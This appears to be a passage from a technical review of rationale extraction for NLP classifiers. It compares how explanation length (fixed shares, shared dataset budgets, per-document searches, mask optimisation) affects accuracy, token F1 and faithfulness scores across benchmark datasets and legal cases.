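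Agreement with human rationales depends on length even more directly than accuracy does. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) gives token F1 scores for several methods at three target lengths. These are the results for beer palate, in percent. NIR adds noise to the selected words during training, and Inter_RAT tries to remove misleading correlations in the data.

| Method | About 10% kept | About 20% kept | About 30% kept |
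|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 58.7 | **58.8** | 41.5 |
| FR | **60.2** | 51.7 | 40.1 |
| Inter_RAT | 48.2 | 49.4 | **41.7** |
| NIR | 46.2 | 45.9 | 32.2 |

FR does better than the standard design at 10% but worse at 20%, so the conclusion of a paper that tested only one of these lengths would depend on the length used.

Part of the fall at 30% is arithmetic. The selection rate times precision equals the marked share times recall, because both give the share of text that is both selected and marked. For the standard design, this gives a marked share of 12.4%. Even a perfect selector that keeps 30% of the text must then include many unmarked words, so its precision can't exceed about 41%, and its F1 score can't exceed 58%. The limit on F1 is 76% at 20% and 86% at the shortest length. An F1 score of 41.5% at 30% is therefore better than it seems, and scores from papers that used different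 lengths are not comparable.

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid choosing a single length by averaging scores over 19 of them. They rank the words of each text, keep the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, and average F1, sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately over these lengths. But the long selections make the averages less sensitive to differences between models, because any two selections that each keep 95% of a text must share at least 90% of it.

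On film reviews, a random ranking had an average F1 score of 0.33, and a model trained on human-marked words had 0.51. When Brinner and Zarrieß instead kept as many words in each review as the annotators had marked, the random ranking scored 0.31 and the model 0.63, so the gap grew from 19 to 31 points. Averaging only over short selections, such as 5% to 30%, would keep more of this gap.

They also include the random ranking in all their tables as a baseline for the other scores. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, the standard select-then-predict design had an average F1 score of 0.29, only three points above random. Without the baseline, a reader couldn't tell that the design had learned so little about where the evidence is.

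### What recent papers report

Recent papers on select-then-predict models usually report the selection rate a model actually reached, along with its accuracy and its agreement with human rationales. Readers need this rate because the length targets used in training are often soft, so models can miss them. In the 10% column for beer palate in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the standard design kept 9.3% of the text and Inter_RAT kept 13.0%, or 40% more. Readers could not see this difference if the paper gave only the 10% target.

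Because a predictor can be accurate even when the selection is meaningless, the same paper focuses on agreement with human rationales. Its method trains an attacker network to find words that mislead the predictor, then teaches the predictor to ignore them. Adding this to the standard design and to FR raised the F1 score in all 18 comparisons (three beer aspects at three lengths for each design), which is much better evidence than one gain at one length.

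However, all its experiments on text use a single random seed. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues trained each model with five seeds, and the standard design's F1 score on beer aroma had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The changes of rank in the palate table could be partly due to similar variation between seeds.

The same goes for accuracy. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the standard design's accuracy on beer appearance was 79.7% at the shortest length, 86.3% at the middle one and 84.3% at the longest. Across the three beer aspects, accuracy rose in three of the six steps to a longer rationale and fell in the other three. Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds for appearance, so one seed per length can't show whether accuracy on that aspect really stops rising. At these lengths, the choice of seed may affect accuracy as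 much as the amount of text does.

Liu and colleagues report the average selection rate with its standard deviation, but most of their text experiments use only one target, about 15%. For the standard design on beer appearance, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, small enough to rule out a hidden collapse like that in Dai and Goebel's ten runs. Readers can't rule out such a collapse from a table that compares models after a test-time cut.

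Testing several lengths with several seeds would combine the strengths of these papers, but some models would need many more training runs than others. Three lengths and five seeds take 15 runs per dataset. A model that also needs a 20-run search for each new length, as Lei and colleagues' model did in Jain and colleagues' experiments, would take 75 runs.

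## One fraction for every document, or a length for each

Selecting the same fraction of every document makes models easier to compare, but it assumes that evidence grows in proportion to document length. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes this assumption in earlier work that kept 10% of each input. Under that rule, a document ten times as long gets a rationale ten times as long, even if it contains no more evidence.

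### How a uniform share misses the evidence

Suppose the preset share is 20% and a selector ranks the words perfectly, so that it keeps all the words annotators marked before it keeps any others. These are its scores for three invented reviews:

| Review | Words marked | Words kept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words, of which one decides the label | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
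| 700 words, of which one 20-word sentence decides the label | 20 | 140 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 100 words, half of them evidence | 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Suppose a selector ranks words perfectly by importance and keeps the top 20% of every review. In a 700-word review with 20 words of evidence, it keeps 140 words, 120 of them irrelevant, and a reader can't tell which 20 mattered. In a 100-word review with 50 words of evidence, it keeps 20 and cuts the other 30. A better ranking can't fix either error. If annotators marked a share m of the words and the selector keeps a share f, the best possible F1 is 2 × min(m, f)/(m + f), which equals 1 only when m = f.

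Human annotations do vary this much. Jain and colleagues based their preset shares on averages, but they also list the highest share that annotators marked in any document of each test set. The last column shows the highest possible recall on that document at the preset share.

| Dataset | Preset share | Highest share marked | Best possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 34% | 0.29 |
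| MultiRC | 20% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Movies | 30% | 91% | 0.33 |

These are the most extreme documents, and such cases may be rare.

The amount of evidence also seems to grow more slowly than the length of the text. The shares that Carton, Rathore and Tan reported for human rationales come to about 6 words in an average SST sentence and 87 words in an average film review. The reviews are about 46 times as long as the sentences, but their rationales are about 15 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two sets of rationales come from different kinds of annotation.

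### One budget for the whole dataset

In Jain and colleagues' variation of FRESH that chooses words across a whole dataset, all the documents share one budget of words. For top-k selection, it works as follows:

1. Multiply the preset share by the total number of words in the dataset. The result is the budget.
2. Give each document its highest-scoring words up to a smaller minimum share, so that none ends up empty.
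3. Spend the rest of the budget on the highest-scoring remaining words, whichever documents they are in.

For two ten-word reviews, a share of 20% allows four words in total, and a minimum of 10% guarantees each review one word. If the next-best words score 0.3 and 0.2 in the first review and 0.8 and 0.7 in the second, both remaining selections go to the second review, giving it three words and leaving the first with one.

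For contiguous selection, the program starts with the shortest allowed span in every document. It then adds one word at a time, always to the span where this raises the total score most.

The table shows the change in macro F1, in points, from using a shared budget instead of selecting the same fraction of every document. Bold marks differences with a p-value below 0.05.

| Dataset | Top-k, gradients | Top-k, attention | Contiguous, gradients | Contiguous, attention |
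|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | +1.20 | −0.25 | −0.97 | **−1.33** |
| AGNews | −0.14 | – | **−4.33** | **−2.57** |
| Evidence Inference | −1.39 | +0.53 | −1.26 | −1.45 |
| Movies | −0.20 | +0.40 | **−2.21** | **−2.32** |
| MultiRC | +0.66 | +0.12 | −0.41 | −0.38 |

One result, for AGNews, is missing because the published row has −1.0000 for the difference, the test statistic and the p-value, evidently as a placeholder.

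Jain and colleagues report no significant difference. Their results are consistent with this for top-k selection, where no p-value is below 0.12, but not for contiguous selection, where all ten differences are negative and five have p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about one p-value that low in 19 tests. Most of the losses are small, but the shared budget lowered performance by more than four points on AGNews with gradient scores.

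The program looks only one word ahead when it lengthens a span, which may be the cause. In "fresh and delicious", a span that starts at "fresh" has to include "and" before it can reach "delicious". Adding "and" gains almost nothing, so the budget goes to another document. Top-k selection doesn't have this problem, because it can skip "and".

The test measures only how well a classifier predicts labels, so it doesn't settle whether a uniform share is harmful. A classifier can often ignore 120 words of padding that would mislead a reader. Comparing each document's rationale with the human one would be a more direct test. A shared budget is also impractical for a single new document, unless one derives a minimum score from earlier documents and keeps every word above it.

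Like HardKuma and the sparse prior, a shared budget limits only the average length of the selections. Lengths can therefore vary between documents, but the model could still select all of a single document. Jain and colleagues' minimum share at least rules out empty selections. Varying lengths can also reveal the label, so anyone who relaxes the uniform share for a select-then-predict model should check whether lengths differ between classes.

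### Testing every length up to a ceiling

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose a length for each document by measuring how much a classifier depends on the selected words. Their method explains a classifier that has already learned from full texts:

1. Score every word with a method such as attention or gradients.
2. For each length k from 1 to a maximum N, mask the k highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring span of k words.
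3. Run the classifier on the remaining text and measure how far its output moves from the output on the full text.
4. Keep the length that moves the output most. The masked words are the rationale.

The next table applies this to the sample beer review, with the word scores from the test-time example and invented probabilities.

| Masked words | Probability of *positive* | Fall from the full text |
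|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | – |
| wonderful | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| wonderful, taste | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| wonderful, taste, truly | 0.52 | **0.45** |
| wonderful, taste, truly, dull | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The best length is three words. Masking "dull" as well raises the probability again, because "dull" counts against a positive label. But with a maximum of 20%, the method could choose only one or two words.

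Chrysostomou and Aletras tested the method on SST, AGNews, Evidence Inference and MultiRC, with N set to the preset shares that Jain and colleagues had used. They measured the change in output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Measuring the fall in the predicted label's probability, as in the example, worked about as well.

The method also tries several ways of scoring the words in each document and keeps the one that changed the output most. The table gives comprehensiveness for top-k selection, rescaled so that 1 is best.

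| Chosen separately for each document | SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Length | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Scoring method | **0.57** | **0.41** | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.39 | **0.86** | **0.62** |

Choosing only the length of each rationale made little difference, while choosing the scoring method helped on every dataset. With contiguous selection, choosing the length raised comprehensiveness by 0.01 to 0.07. Sufficiency fell on all four datasets with both contiguous and top-k selection, as expected with shorter rationales. On SST with top-k, for example, it fell from 0.68 to 0.61.

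Gains in comprehensiveness are weak evidence here, because the method picks the length that maximises almost the same quantity. If N is one of the options, the chosen length should never do noticeably worse than N, yet it did worse on SST and AGNews. This may be because the paper gives the search as "range(1,N)", which in Python stops at N − 1. Losing one word would matter most in short texts like these.

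A bigger weakness is that the chosen length depends on the ceiling. Chrysostomou and Aletras repeated the experiment with N doubled. These are the average lengths for contiguous selection:

| Dataset | Usual ceiling | Average length | Doubled ceiling | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 15.5% | 40% | 28.4% |
| AGNews | 20% | 14.9% | 40% | 31.5% |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 7.1% | 20% | 13.7% |
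| MultiRC | 20% | 15.1% | 40% | 28.4% |

Raising the ceiling roughly doubled the average explanation length on every dataset. If the method had found how much evidence each document contains, the higher ceiling would have changed only the explanations that needed to be longer. The ceiling is still a preset fraction that largely determines the length, although explanations for individual documents can fall below it.

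In one of their examples, "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed share of 20% selects "incredibly", while their flexible-length method selects "incredibly dull". But they had raised the method's limit to 40% for this example, and a fixed share of 40% would also have selected two words.

An example from Evidence Inference is more convincing. The text reports that a treatment improved scores at 3 and 6 months but made no difference at 12 months. The classifier wrongly predicted an increase at 12 months. The fixed-length rationale includes the correct answer, which makes the error hard to understand. The shorter rationale stops after the early improvement that probably misled the classifier. Both rationales got perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so neither measure reflects the shorter one's advantage.

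Because the classifier reads the full text, the method can't guarantee that words outside the rationale had no influence. It also needs a separate run of the classifier for each length it tests. Testing lengths in steps of 2% of the text instead of one word at a time reduced the average time for a MultiRC item from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds.

### Lengths without a preset ceiling

A method described as adaptive may still select a preset share of its input. *TEFM* (2026), which explains predictions from structured data, describes its selection as "input-adaptive", but only the choice of features adapts to the input. It sets the number of features to reach a target share, such as 5–30%.

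One natural definition of the right length is the size of the smallest set of words that leaves the prediction unchanged. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that finding this set for a common type of neural network is NP-complete, even when each removed feature is replaced with a fixed value, so no known algorithm can find the set quickly in all cases. Even approximating the smallest size reasonably well is hard in the worst case.

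They therefore train a network to output a label and a score for every input feature, and select the features whose scores reach a threshold. The loss has three parts:

loss = prediction loss + λ × loss from the selected features + ξ × sum of the feature scores

Selections can vary freely in size between inputs. But only the last term keeps them short, and someone has to tune its weight ξ, as with the ordinary length penalty.

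Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, also put a price on length, but search for a separate mask for each text. Their method, MaRC, leaves a trained classifier unchanged and gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1. Values near 0 blend the word into an uninformative padding token. MaRC then adjusts the mask to minimise

−log p(label | kept text) + log p(label | removed text) + α × (average mask value)² + a smoothness term

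The first two terms reward a mask that keeps all the evidence and leaves none behind. Because the length term is squared, each extra word increases the penalty more than the last. With α = 1, as in the experiments, raising the average mask value from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.0021 to the penalty, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.0181. The selection can therefore be longer for a text with a lot of evidence than for one with little.

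But the result is a set of mask values, and someone still has to decide how many words to show. Brinner and Zarrieß predict this number from human rationales. For each film review, they calculate the percentage of words with a mask value above 0.1. They then average the shares of words that annotators marked in the other reviews, giving more weight to reviews with a similar percentage. The explanation length varies between reviews, but predicting it requires human annotations for similar texts.

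MaRC's token F1 was 0.473, compared with at most 0.436 for the other methods, whose explanation lengths were set in the same way. The comparison is fair, but the score is not high. Annotators marked 31.4% of the words on average, and selecting every word of a review with that share marked would give an F1 of 0.48. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text with BERT.

In one evaluation of their later work on transformers, Brinner and Zarrieß kept exactly as many words as annotators had marked, which is impossible for a new text without annotations. People also disagree about the length and content of rationales, which *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) gives as one reason for its conclusion that no single way of rationalising a model suits every case.

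Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, keep each word that scores above the text's average and higher than both its neighbours. This requires no annotations and no penalty for each selected word. In the beer review, the average score is 0.68, so the rule keeps "dull" and "taste". It also keeps "wonderful", the last word, if a word with only one neighbour can qualify. It drops "truly", despite its score of 0.81, because "wonderful" is next to it and scores higher.

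Texts in the e-SNLI dataset average 21 tokens, of which annotators highlighted 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. On this dataset, the rule kept an average of 4.5 to 7.3 tokens, depending on the scoring method. For two gradient-based methods, it increased agreement with other scoring methods by 0.01 and 0.10 compared with always keeping one token, but by only 0.01 and 0.02 compared with always keeping four. It brought no improvement over fixed lengths above five tokens. The rule is therefore most useful when nobody knows roughly how many words people would mark.

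### Flexible lengths in court cases

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested MaRC and the method of Chrysostomou and Aletras on European Court of Human Rights cases, using a classifier that predicted whether the court had found a violation. They adapted Chrysostomou and Aletras's method to select several passages per case, each at least five tokens long and at most 2.5% of the document. A legal expert then judged the rationales for ten cases without seeing the rest of the text.

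| Method | Sufficiency (1 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Cases where the rationale neither supported the outcome nor was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | – |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

The expert rejected most rationales from both methods, often because they were fragments such as "stated that, based". More text would not necessarily have helped, because a method can select enough text for a case and still cut it in the wrong places. For the same ten cases, MaRC selected 168 passages with 5,183 tokens in total, while another expert selected 91 passages with 3,959 tokens, keeping whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them.

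Letting each method choose its own length also makes the scores harder to compare. Namazov and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they removed the same percentage of words for every method and retrained the classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras's method now did better than MaRC, and plain attention scores did best. Length may not be the only reason for the reversal, because this test ranks individual words, whereas both methods had selected whole spans before.
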